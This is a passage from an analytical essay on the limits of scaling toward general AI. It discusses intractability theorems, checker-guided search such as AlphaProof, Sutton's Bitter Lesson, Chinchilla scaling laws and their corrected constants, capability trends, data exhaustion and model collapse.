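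Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, conclude from such theorems that settling open mathematical questions will remain difficult for machines, for much the same reason as for people. They add that the computer successes they examined relied on brute-force search and concerned statements that a single example can prove. Checking individual cases, however many, cannot prove a statement about all numbers, such as the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

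Dean and Naibo's examples predate the 2026 results on open problems, and they accept that an automated system could in principle settle a famous question. The theorems about proof search don't identify which open questions have proofs short enough to find.

### Finding a theory of the mind

A first-principles approach to human-level AI could start from a theory of how people think, but no one has such a theory. *How hard is cognitive science?* (Rich, de Haan and colleagues, 2021) argues that finding one is itself intractable. Three of its four authors later worked on the Ingenia theorem, and the two arguments are similar.

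Rich and colleagues imagine a scientist, Dr. Conjectura, who has an error-free list of situations and what a person did in each. Conjectura must find an explanation that fits the whole list and is short enough to publish. The explanation can be a description of what the mind computes or an algorithm for computing it, and Conjectura can restrict the search to a favourite type of theory. Rich and colleagues prove that, for some languages for stating the theories, no polynomial-time procedure finds a suitable explanation for every possible list, assuming P ≠ NP. If explanations can be any length, some versions of the problem have no algorithm at all.

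The problem remains intractable even if the explanation has to fit only half the list. Rich and colleagues conclude that cognitive science can't be reduced to a fixed, efficient procedure, and recommend that researchers try many different approaches.

This is reasonable advice, but the theorem has the same gap as the Ingenia theorem. It covers procedures that must work for every list, whereas psychologists study one species. A problem can be hard in general without being hard in a particular case. In physics, finding the shortest law that fits arbitrary measurements is also hard, but Newton found his law of gravity.

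The Ingenia theorem doesn't apply to someone who already has a correct theory, because van Rooij and colleagues give Dr. Ingenia only samples of behaviour. Suppose a theory of the mind specified everything except 20 yes-or-no settings. That would leave about a million candidate programs, few enough to test each one against the samples. With 1,000 unknown settings, testing every candidate would be infeasible, though there might be a shortcut. So even an incomplete theory can make an otherwise impossible search easy, as the equation of motion did when it left only the ball's top speed to measure.

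Together, the two theorems give no reason to prefer one approach over the other. If worst-case hardness counts against learning human behaviour from samples, it also counts against inferring a theory of the mind from the same samples.

### Letting a network guess and a program check

Rich and colleagues also prove that checking a guessed explanation against the list is quick. Many hard problems share this feature, so the two approaches can work together, with a learned model proposing answers and an exact program testing them.

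Dean and Naibo discuss one such system, which searched for cap sets. These can be illustrated with the card game Set. Each of its 81 cards has four features, such as colour and shape, and each feature comes in three varieties. Three cards form a "set" if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. A cap set is a collection of cards that contains no set, and the largest has 20 cards. Mathematicians want to know how large a cap set can be when the cards have more features.

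Romera-Paredes and colleagues at Google DeepMind had a language model write short programs for building such collections. Another program ran them, scored the results and put the best programs back into the model's prompt. For eight features, the system found a collection of 512 cards, up from the previous record of 496. This is easy to check because, for any two cards, exactly one other card would complete a set. The checker goes through all 130,816 pairs and confirms that the third card is never in the collection. Because results are checked this way, the language model could write any number of useless programs without harming the final result.

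Google DeepMind's AlphaProof applies the idea to mathematical proofs in Lean. To prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, for example, one can write the numbers as 2m and 2n and rewrite their sum as 2(m + n). Lean accepts this step because it follows from the rules of algebra, but would reject the step if a model rewrote the sum as 2mn instead.

AlphaProof's neural network suggests promising next steps, a search tries them, and Lean checks each one. The network then trains on the successful proofs to improve its suggestions. It practised on millions of problems that a language model had translated into Lean. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generates many variants of the problem and learns from those first. In July 2024 it solved three of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, after people had translated them into Lean. A separate geometry system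 solved a fourth, and the combined score was equivalent to a silver medal. AlphaProof needed up to three days for some problems, while contestants get nine hours in total. In 2025 ByteDance's Seed-Prover and Harmonic's Aristotle each produced Lean proofs for five of the six problems from the next Olympiad. Lean also checked many of the proofs in the 2026 results on open problems.

A checker can make an unreliable model useful by rejecting its incorrect proofs. If a model has a one in 1,000 chance of proposing a correct proof, and its attempts are independent, about 6,900 attempts give it a 99.9% chance of finding one. People can trust the proof without trusting the model, as long as the Lean statement means what they think it does. But if the model's chance of success is 10⁻³⁰ per attempt, even fast checking won't make the search practical, so success still depends on how well the model has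 learned to guess.

The method needs a test that a program can run, as does training with rewards for correct answers. Many problems have no such test, so an exact checker can be only part of a general system.

### Sutton's "Bitter Lesson"

The history of AI gives some reason to be wary of building human knowledge into machines. In the essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that researchers have repeatedly tried this, and that it usually helps at first but more general methods overtake it as computing gets cheaper. He names two such methods, search and learning, which keep improving with more computing. In 1997, for example, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov mainly by searching enormous numbers of positions, which disappointed researchers who had tried to program a human understanding of chess. Similar things happened in Go,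 speech recognition and image recognition.

The examples in Sutton's essay don't support reading it as an argument for learning and against exact rules, as people sometimes do. Deep Blue and AlphaGo Zero both had the exact rules of their games built in, though AlphaGo Zero used no human advice on how to play well. AlphaProof is similar, since Lean determines which steps are valid, while learning and search choose the steps. More computing helps both halves of such a system by allowing more training and more attempts, so Sutton's argument supports these hybrids more than it counts against them.

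Sutton's argument does count against hybrids in which people write down how to solve the problem. Weather forecasting is a partial example. General-purpose networks overtook numerical models that experts had refined for decades, but the networks trained on data that those models had helped to produce. The orbit experiments are evidence against his view. A transformer trained on 20 billion tokens did not learn Newton's law, but a smaller experiment succeeded after a few changes to the transformer's inputs and training. A supporter of Sutton could reply that the network with less physics built in still made better predictions.

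The essay also generalises from a few well-known cases and doesn't say how long general methods take to win. A company that needs a reliable system next year may reasonably build in what it knows, even if a more general method will be better in 20 years.

Sutton himself doesn't regard language models as a clear example of his lesson. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he pointed out that they use huge amounts of computing but also depend on human knowledge from text. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. So he agrees with the sceptics that imitating people is a poor route to general intelligence, but his alternative is another kind of learning.

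## What do scaling laws predict, and what do they leave out?

Sutton argues that learning keeps improving with more computing but doesn't say how fast. Researchers have measured the rate for language models. A scaling law is a fitted formula for how a model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token, falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. Optimists often cite these laws as evidence that larger budgets will lead to general intelligence, but the laws predict only loss, and how loss relates to ability is a separate question.

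### Measuring a scaling law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) found that loss follows a power law, so it appears as a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. For a tenfold increase in computing, the paper recommended making the model 5.5 times as large but training it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Many developers did something similar. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens.

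In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) reached a different conclusion after training more than 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. In one experiment, they fixed nine computing budgets and trained models of several sizes on each. A small model can train on more tokens than a large one with the same budget. For each budget, plotting loss against model size gave a U-shaped curve, with the best size at its lowest point. As the budget grew, the best size and the best number of tokens grew at about the same rate, so a developer who doubles one should also double the other.

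Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which controls how far each training step changes the parameters. Training works best when the learning rate falls gradually to its lowest value near the end of the run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same learning-rate schedule for every model, so the losses they recorded partway through a run were higher than those a shorter run with its own schedule would have reached. This distorted their comparison between model size and data.

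Hoffmann and colleagues then tested the new rule well outside the range of the experiment. Gopher's budget was nearly 200 times the largest of the nine, and the rule implied that a model a quarter of Gopher's size, trained on about four times as many tokens, would do better. They trained this model, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests.

Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter became a rule of thumb. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that this ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the cost of running the model afterwards. Many developers now train smaller models on far more tokens per parameter, because smaller models are cheaper to run.

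### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues also fitted a formula to their results:

L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers estimate from the training runs.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because people may continue the same text in different ways. The term A/Nᵅ is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/Dᵝ is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the sizes of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. The two terms make up the reducible loss, the part that more computing can remove.

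The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, the formula gives

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94

Training takes roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, because each parameter takes part in about two operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training corrects it. A model ten times as large, trained on ten times as many tokens, therefore needs about 100 times the computing. For that model, the formula gives

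L = 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.81

The reducible loss has fallen from 0.247 to 0.124, so 100 times the computing has halved it.

The larger model assigns the next token a typical probability of 16.3%, up from Chinchilla's 14.4%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only 18.5%. The gain is small for a single token, but it multiplies over a longer text. The larger model assigns a typical passage of 100 tokens about 200,000 times as much probability as Chinchilla does.

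### The corrected constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found that the constants published by Hoffmann and colleagues don't fit the data. They didn't have the original measurements, so they recovered 240 of them from a graph in Hoffmann and colleagues' paper, reading each model's loss from the colour of its dot. Hoffmann and colleagues had also reported a margin of error so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

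One of the original researchers confirmed that the fitting program had stopped too early because it averaged the errors over the data points instead of adding them, which made the numbers very small. Rounding also made the fit worse. The paper gives β as 0.28, but its source file has 0.2849, and at 100 billion tokens this difference alone changes the data term by about 13%.

| | Published constants | Re-analysed constants |
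|---|---|---|
| E | 1.69 | 1.8172 |
| A and α | 406.4 and 0.34 | 482.01 and 0.3478 |
| B and β | 410.7 and 0.28 | 2085.43 and 0.3658 |
| Loss for Chinchilla | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Loss with ten times the parameters and tokens | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Reducible loss, before and after | 0.247 and 0.124 | 0.157 and 0.069 |

The two versions nearly agree about Chinchilla but disagree about what lies beyond it. The published constants predict a loss of 1.81 for 100 times the computing. According to the re-analysed constants, no model of any size could get there, because even a perfect predictor would have a loss of 1.82. (The new value of E has a standard error of 0.03, so the data don't settle this.)

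A simple check shows that the new constants are better. For a given computing budget, the split between model size and data is best when shifting a little computing from one to the other no longer helps. In this formula, that happens when α times the size term equals β times the data term. For Chinchilla, the published constants make these products 0.028 and 0.046, which implies that Hoffmann and colleagues should have trained a smaller model on more data. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that these constants imply a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts the original paper's other two methods. The re-analysed constants make the products 0.0283 and 0.0275, so Chinchilla's 20 tokens per parameter is close to the best ratio.

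### A steep power, but not an exponential

With the best split between model size and data, each halving of the reducible loss takes about 91 times as much computing under the published constants and 49 times as much under the re-analysed ones. If accuracy means one divided by the reducible loss, the computing required grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy or the 5.6th, respectively.

That is a lot of compute, but exponential growth would require far more. With the published constants, three halvings multiply the compute needed by 91³, or about 750,000. If compute grew exponentially with accuracy and the first halving also multiplied it by 91, three halvings would multiply it by 91⁷, or about 5 × 10¹³.

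Scaling laws don't show that the Ingenia theorem is wrong, even though a task counts as tractable when the resources it needs grow as a fixed power. The theorem concerns how those resources grow with n, the length of the situations a learner must handle. The formula for the loss doesn't contain n. It describes how the resources grow with accuracy on one kind of text, and they could follow a power law at every n while growing exponentially as n increases.

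The scaling law does count against a looser claim by van Rooij and colleagues, that learning from people takes an astronomical number of samples. Language models have kept getting better at predicting human text as their training data has grown by ordinary multiples, at least at the text lengths and levels of accuracy researchers have tried.

A fit over a limited range also can't establish what happens outside it. Suppose the reducible loss falls in proportion to 1/(log C)^7.1, where C is the number of operations. Over the nine compute budgets that Hoffmann and colleagues used, this curve can stay within 2% of a power law with their exponents, so it would be very hard to tell from the measurements which curve is right. But after the reducible loss has halved ten more times, the power law requires about 4 × 10¹⁹ times as much computing, and the other curve requires about 10³⁵ times as much.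 The computing required by the second curve eventually grows faster than any fixed power of the accuracy.

The fitted formula appears to be only approximate. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed a slight bend in their results, so projections from their smallest models differed from projections from their largest. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to smaller runs and found that it predicted larger runs less accurately as the gap in computing widened. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of more than 50 papers on scaling laws, found that researchers' choices about training and curve fitting can lead to significantly different conclusions.

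Nobody has fully explained why power laws fit. One suggestion is that they come from power laws in language, such as a few words being very common and most being rare. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) casts doubt on this with an artificial language that has no such pattern. Its "sentences" are random walks on a random network of 8,000 points joined by 50,000 lines. Small transformers trained to predict the next point still followed a power law. When the amount of data was varied, an exponential curve fitted the results with about 24 times the average squared error of a power law. This suggests that power laws are a common result of training transformers, so finding one for human text is weak evidence that human text is special.

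### From loss to ability

Models with lower loss are usually more capable. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports that models trained on the same text have similar abilities when they have the same loss, even if they differ in size, training length or design. The relation between loss and ability can change if the training text changes, and even with the same text, a lower loss doesn't always bring better results on a particular task.

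The average can also hide an important change. Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem, and a model's probability for the right answer rises from 1% to 90%. The penalty on those tokens drops by 4.5 nats, but the average loss drops by only 0.0045. In the Chinchilla example, the loss fell by 27 times as much, and the formula doesn't show which tokens the improvement came from.

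In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) found that scores on some of the 66 tests they studied rise steadily with scale, while others level off or get worse. They trained a neural network to predict a model's future scores from its earlier scores and its losses on individual tokens. The network's predictions of accuracy were off by 1.99% on average, compared with 3.56% for the usual S-shaped curves. So a model's ability on a task is often predictable, but the prediction requires results on that task and not just the average loss.

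### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues collected examples of what they called emergent abilities. On tests such as adding three-digit numbers, smaller models scored close to zero or no better than chance, while models above a certain size did much better. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted the improvement. If this is common, a smooth scaling law could fail to show abrupt changes in what models can do.

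Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps are artefacts of how researchers score the answers. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and counts as correct only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right 50% of the time, independently of the others, gets 0.1% of answers right. At 80% per token it gets 11%, and at 95% it gets 60%. A steady improvement per token therefore looks like a sudden leap. When Schaeffer and colleagues scored arithmetic answers by how many tokens were wrong, the improvement was much more gradual.

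This explains many sharp curves well, and it undermines the idea that abilities appear suddenly. But all-or-nothing scoring is often appropriate. A program with one wrong token may not run, and a sum with one wrong digit is wrong. Finding a smooth measure after a jump also doesn't show that anyone could have used it to predict the jump. Changing the metric doesn't remove every threshold either. In 2024 Zhengxiao Du and colleagues found tests on which models stayed near chance until their loss fell below a certain level, even with a continuous measure.

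Researchers can't use the formula for the loss to predict which abilities the next model will have, whichever side is right about the metric. For the question of general intelligence, this limit matters more than whether a jump is "real".

### Progress outside the formula

The formula's constants apply to one way of training on one kind of data. Hoffmann and colleagues urge researchers to find methods with larger exponents. If both exponents rose to ½, a value that theory suggests for simpler cases, halving the reducible loss would take 16 times the computing instead of 91.

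The formula also leaves out reinforcement learning and the extra computation a model uses to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index to track progress from all sources. The index combines scores from more than three dozen benchmarks and requires at least four scores per model. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. It found that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models. The best score among models without this kind of reasoning rose by only 6 points a year. The original GPT-4 scored 126 in March 2023, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162 in June 2026.

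The timing suggests that reasoning and reinforcement learning caused much of the faster progress, though companies changed many other things over the same period. DeepSeek's models allow a cleaner comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7, a difference about as large as a year of progress among non-reasoning models. R1 writes much longer answers, however, so part of the gain comes from using more computation on each question.

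Better methods and data also make a model's size a poor guide to its ability. Google's Gemma 4, with 31 billion parameters, scored 142.4 in April 2026, while Llama 3.1, with 405 billion, had scored 129.0 less than two years earlier.

The index has no natural zero and no score that marks general intelligence, so a steady rise of 14 points a year doesn't imply that a system will reach human level on a particular date. The index also depends on which benchmarks exist, and a high benchmark score may not carry over to unfamiliar problems.

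### Computing and its gaps

Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* reports a February 2026 estimate by Epoch that the computing used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, the hundredfold increase in the worked example takes just under three years.

The supply of chips has grown more slowly than the computing power used in the largest training runs. Emberson estimates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If both rates continued, the largest runs' share of that capacity would grow by half every year and be eight times as large after five years. Training compute must therefore eventually grow more slowly unless chip production speeds up. Josh You reports in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* that the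 computing power of the chips sold each quarter is, for now, growing about 2.5-fold a year, more slowly than during a surge in 2023.

Outsiders know much less about individual models. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, its training data and the computing used, and developers of leading closed models have generally kept these figures private since. Without N and D, nobody outside the companies can check the formula's predictions against the leading closed models of 2026. Epoch AI tries to separate the progress due to more computing from that due to better software by comparing models' capabilities with the computing used to train them. For closed models, the computing figures are often rough estimates, so the split is uncertain.

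### Will progress slow down?

The philosopher Toby Ord expects further gains from reinforcement learning to require much more computing. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, he used OpenAI's published results for its reasoning models to compare the effect of more reinforcement learning on their scores with the effect of more inference, the computing a model uses to answer a question. An improvement that took 100 times as much inference took about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning.

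Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning began as a tiny part of the training budget. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord estimates that they can increase reinforcement learning tenfold before it costs as much as pre-training, and perhaps tenfold again after that. By his ratio, this hundredfold increase would help only about as much as letting models use ten times as much inference. Most further gains would then have to come from longer reasoning, which raises the cost of every answer. Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

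Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies that the evidence on how reinforcement learning scales is thin, and that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls quickly. More recent figures support the second point. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes research finding that the price of a given level of performance is falling faster for AI than it did for any other transformative technology. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, finds that the world's capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than its raw computing power. At 4.6 times a year, that capacity would grow a hundredfold in about three years.

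Newer models may also need less reasoning for the same result. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* claims that GPT-6.2 Astra scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work while writing 22% fewer tokens. On another test, it reports a gain of 5.2 points at less than a third of the cost. These are a developer's claims about its own product, and one of the tests is internal. But if they are right, they are hard to reconcile with the view that most further gains require longer answers.

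Falling prices don't fully answer Ord, because they mainly show that abilities that models already had are getting cheaper. The best available model can still become more expensive to run if each new level of ability needs more reasoning than cheaper computing can offset. But Ord's ratio describes the methods of a few early reasoning models. Better methods could change it, just as they can change the constants in a scaling law. The index shows no slowdown up to the summer of 2026, but Ord didn't predict much of a slowdown that early.

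## How much data does each new ability need, and is there enough?

A scaling law for loss averages over all text, so it doesn't show how many examples a model needs to learn a particular thing. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) measured this for models that work with images and concluded that steady improvement on a concept takes exponentially more examples of it. If every ability worked this way, models would do badly at anything people rarely photograph or write about.

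### Counting examples of a concept

The study covered 34 models. Of these, 24 generate pictures from descriptions. The other ten are CLIP models, which learn from captioned pictures on the web to score how well a text fits a picture. To classify a photograph, a CLIP model compares it with the name of every category and picks the best match. Researchers call this "zero-shot" because the model gets no labelled examples from the test.

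Udandarao and colleagues suspected that the models had already seen most of the things in the tests. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 test sets, including objects, places and activities such as brushing teeth, and searched five training collections for them. One program searched the captions for each concept's name, another searched the pictures for the concept itself, and an example counted only if both found it. This check was useful because in one collection 36% of the pictures had no concept in common with their captions.

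Accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of examples. The trend held when the researchers took a collection of 200 million training pictures and removed the 50 million most similar to the tests. It also appeared in models trained entirely on computer-generated pictures and captions.

On such a line, every tenfold increase in examples adds the same number of percentage points. Suppose it adds 10, and a model recognises a concept 40% of the time after seeing 1,000 examples of it. The model would need 10,000 examples to reach 50%, 100,000 to reach 60%, and 10 million to reach 80%, which is 10,000 times as many as it needed for 40%.

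Like a scaling law, the line shows how the data needed grows with accuracy, not with the size of the input, and it comes from a few existing designs. It is therefore not an NP-hardness result, although both involve exponential growth. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, so the growth has to stop. In the example, the line reaches 100% at a billion wormsnake examples, which is a large but fixed number.

Exponential growth of this kind can require less data than a power law. Suppose the error rate followed a power law instead, with the same fall from 60% to 20% as the number of examples grows 10,000-fold. Going from 80% to 90% accuracy would then take about 330 times as many examples, compared with ten times as many on the straight line.

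The study also compares different concepts, and the rare ones may be harder for reasons besides their rarity. For example, telling a wormsnake from other small brown snakes is harder than telling a dog from a car. So ten times as many pictures of wormsnakes might help more or less than the line suggests.

Language models show a similar pattern for facts. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) compared how often facts appeared in the training data of OLMo, an openly documented model, with how often the model recalled them. After about 1.7 trillion tokens of training, the correlation between recall and the logarithm of frequency was 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (Merullo, 2025) used a model's internal numbers to estimate how often a term had appeared in its training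 data. The method also worked on a second model with different training data.

### The long tail

More than two thirds of the concepts that Udandarao and colleagues counted were almost absent from the training datasets. Different teams had built these datasets in different ways, but mostly the same concepts were rare in each. The researchers gathered 130,000 new pictures of 290 of the rarest concepts, including eggnog and the tropical kingbird, and tested 40 CLIP models on them. The models scored up to 20 percentage points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet, though the gap was narrowing among the most capable models.

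Statisticians call such a distribution long-tailed, meaning that a few things are very common and a great many are rare. Suppose people mention each of a million facts in proportion to 1 divided by its rank, where the most common fact has rank 1. Words in English follow a similar pattern. The rarer half of the facts then get only 5% of the mentions. In a collection with 10 million mentions, the most common fact appears about 700,000 times and the thousandth about 700 times, but the millionth may not appear at all. With ten times as much text, the millionth would appear about seven times.

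Situations have a long tail too. Most driving is uneventful, but a driver also has to cope with a sofa on the motorway or a flock of escaped ostriches. Each kind of event is rare, but there are so many kinds that any driver will eventually meet one.

### Rare facts and general rules

The tail is a more serious problem when a model has to memorise each item than when it can work the item out. A model can't infer an obscure poet's birthplace from other facts, so if no document gives it, the model can only guess. But someone who has learned to add column by column can add any of the 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers. As the calculation with 1,000-bit rules showed, the number of examples needed to learn a rule depends on the rule's length, not on how many cases it covers.

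Most of the concepts in the image study have to be memorized, since nobody can deduce what a wormsnake looks like from pictures of other things. The straight line is therefore weak evidence of how many examples it takes to learn a rule. But a model that seems to have learned a rule may still rely partly on memory. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that language models did arithmetic much better with numbers that were common in their training text, in some cases by more than 70 percentage points.

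*LongTail-Swap* (2025), which tests how well language models handle rare words, provides some evidence that how well a model learns a word depends on more than how often it sees that word. It compared models trained on 10 million words with models trained on 100 million. For words that appeared the same number of times in training, the models with more text did better, even though a word that appears ten times in 100 million words is rarer in the language than one that appears ten times in 10 million. Evidently, what a model learns from the rest of its text helps it learn more from each example, as would happen if it were learning general rules of grammar.

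Missing facts are also easier to fix than missing rules, because a system with a search engine can look them up, as people do.

### The stock of human text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2022) originally predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. The most recent revision, from June 2024, starts from an estimate that Google's index holds about 250 billion web pages, averaging 7,000 bytes of plain text each. At four bytes per token, that is about 440 trillion tokens. After allowing for the uncertainty in each number, the paper puts the total at 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

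Much of this is spam, duplicates or gibberish, and Villalobos and colleagues (2024) judge that only 10% to 40% of the web text left after removing duplicates is worth training on. But a model can be trained on the same text several times. After adjusting for both, they estimate an effective stock of 300 trillion tokens, and are 90% confident that it is between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion. The new estimate is much higher than the old one partly because later experiments showed that carefully filtered web pages can be better training data than collections of books and papers.

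Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, one of the largest known training sets in 2024. The largest sets had been growing 2.4-fold a year, and at that rate 15 trillion becomes 300 trillion in about three and a half years. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that developers will most likely use up the stock of text in 2028, with an 80% chance that this happens between 2026 and 2032. The stock would run out about a year earlier if developers trained moderately smaller models on more text, as many do.

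The forecast has held up reasonably well. A training run that used the whole stock, with the best split between model size and data, would take about 5 × 10²⁸ operations. In September 2026 Epoch AI still listed Grok 4, released in July 2025, as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶. If training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will close that hundredfold gap in 2028. But some of that compute now goes to reinforcement learning, which doesn't use up web text, so the stock may last longer.

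Hiring writers would not help much. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing all day would produce 70 trillion words a year and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Private messages and closed social networks hold more text than the indexed web, but using all of it would delay the shortage by only about a year and a half and seriously violate people's privacy.

Running out of text would not stop progress immediately. Under the loss formula, a model trained on 300 trillion tokens would have only 0.01 to 0.04 nats of loss due to limited data, depending on the constants used. This is a long extrapolation, but it suggests the shortage would barely affect average loss. It would probably matter most for rare facts, because a fact the text never mentions stays unknown however large the model is.

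### Reading the same text again

Repeated passes are the simplest way to stretch a limited supply. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) found that they help with diminishing returns, and fitted a formula for their value:

effective data = U + U × R × (1 − e^(−r/R))

U is the amount of unique text, r is the number of repeats after the first pass, and R is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose their value. With R = 15, roughly the fitted value, four passes are worth 3.7 times the original text and 16 passes are worth 10.5 times. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (2025) points out that the formula has a ceiling. Here it is 16 times the original text, however many passes the model makes.

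Even this is too optimistic for a model trained in the usual way. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) trained models on only 200 million tokens, with no limit on computing. After enough passes over the text, the loss began to rise because the model was memorising the text instead of learning patterns that carried over to new text. Making the model larger didn't help for long either, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million.

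Two changes helped. The first was to make weight decay about 30 times stronger than usual. Weight decay pulls a model's parameters towards zero during training, which discourages memorising. With this change, loss fell steadily as model size increased, towards a limit of 3.43. The second was to train several models separately and average their predictions, since each learns somewhat different patterns. Three models of 300 million parameters together did better than the projected limit for a single model of any size. Kim and colleagues estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to match the result of both changes combined.

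That estimate comes from comparing the projected limits of fitted curves, and the training set was 75,000 times smaller than Llama 3's. In a second test, closer to practice, the researchers continued training an existing model on mathematical text. Training on 4 billion tokens with repetition and averaging gave better results than training on 73 billion tokens with the standard method.

Newer work supports this. Baron, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling*, trained on 100 million tokens and reached a loss more than 0.15 nats lower than earlier recipes. Their recipe kept improving with more computing, while some of the earlier ones got worse. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) reports that sparse training, which updates only some of a network's connections at a time, also makes better use of repeated text.

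These methods need less text but more computing power, which is growing much faster than the supply of text. But if training sets keep growing at their past rate, cutting the text needed to a fifth would delay the shortage by less than two years.

### Training on a model's own output

Models can also write their own training text. According to a 2024 report that Villalobos and colleagues cite, OpenAI's models produced about 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. But such text can lose rare facts. Suppose one document in 10,000 mentions a certain fact, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 10,000 documents to train its successor. There is a 37% chance that none of them mentions the fact, in which case neither the successor nor any later model trained only on the successor's output can learn it.

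Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues demonstrated this loss, which they call model collapse, in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024). They trained a small language model further on Wikipedia articles, had it write a new dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and continued for nine generations. They tested each model on real articles and measured its perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. The first model scored 34, and later generations were worse by 20 to 28 points. The ninth answered a prompt about church architecture by listing jackrabbits with different-coloured tails. When every generation also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor.

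Their method of generating text probably made the collapse worse, because it searched for highly probable continuations and so discarded much of the tail. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar effect in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024). After four generations, the loss was 5.82 when their models sampled at a low temperature, which favours likely words, compared with 2.39 under ordinary sampling.

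Their study's main point was that developers keep old data when new data arrive. They trained a series of tiny models on children's stories. In one version, each model's output replaced the previous training set, and in another it was added to all the earlier data.

| Training data | Loss, 1st model | Loss, 4th model | Loss, 10th model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each model's output replaces the old data | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
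| Same, but with more output each time | 1.82 | 2.18 | not tested |
| Output is added to the old data | 1.82 | 1.74 | not tested |

Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved a version of this for a simple linear model. With replacement, the error after n generations is n times the original error. With accumulation, it is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n² times the original, because each generation's new mistakes are a shrinking part of the whole. That sum never exceeds 1.65. After ten generations, the error is 10 times the original with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

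A weakness of the experiment is that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in very simple language, so the stories had few rare features to lose. In a similar test with pictures of faces, accumulating data slowed the decline but didn't stop it, and details such as glasses became rarer.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves a more pessimistic result. In certain mathematical models, mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises this as showing that even 0.1% synthetic data can halt progress. The theorem is compatible with the previous one because they define collapse differently. Errors can stop growing from one generation to the next and still remain higher than they would be with clean data.

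*Position* (2025), a paper about these conflicting definitions, concludes that a catastrophic decline is unlikely when training still includes real data, but that models will lose some of the tail of the distribution. This seems right, and it means that synthetic text is least useful for the rare facts that more human text would have provided.

Synthetic data are more useful when a proof checker or a game's rules can reject bad examples, because the remaining data contain information that the model didn't have. Such data are meant to differ from human writing, so a theorem that counts every difference as an error measures similarity to people instead of ability. Experiments and conversations with users can also supply new information about the world, which Villalobos and colleagues think models will eventually need to go beyond what people know. However, a laboratory experiment can take weeks,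 while a program can play a game of Go against itself in seconds.

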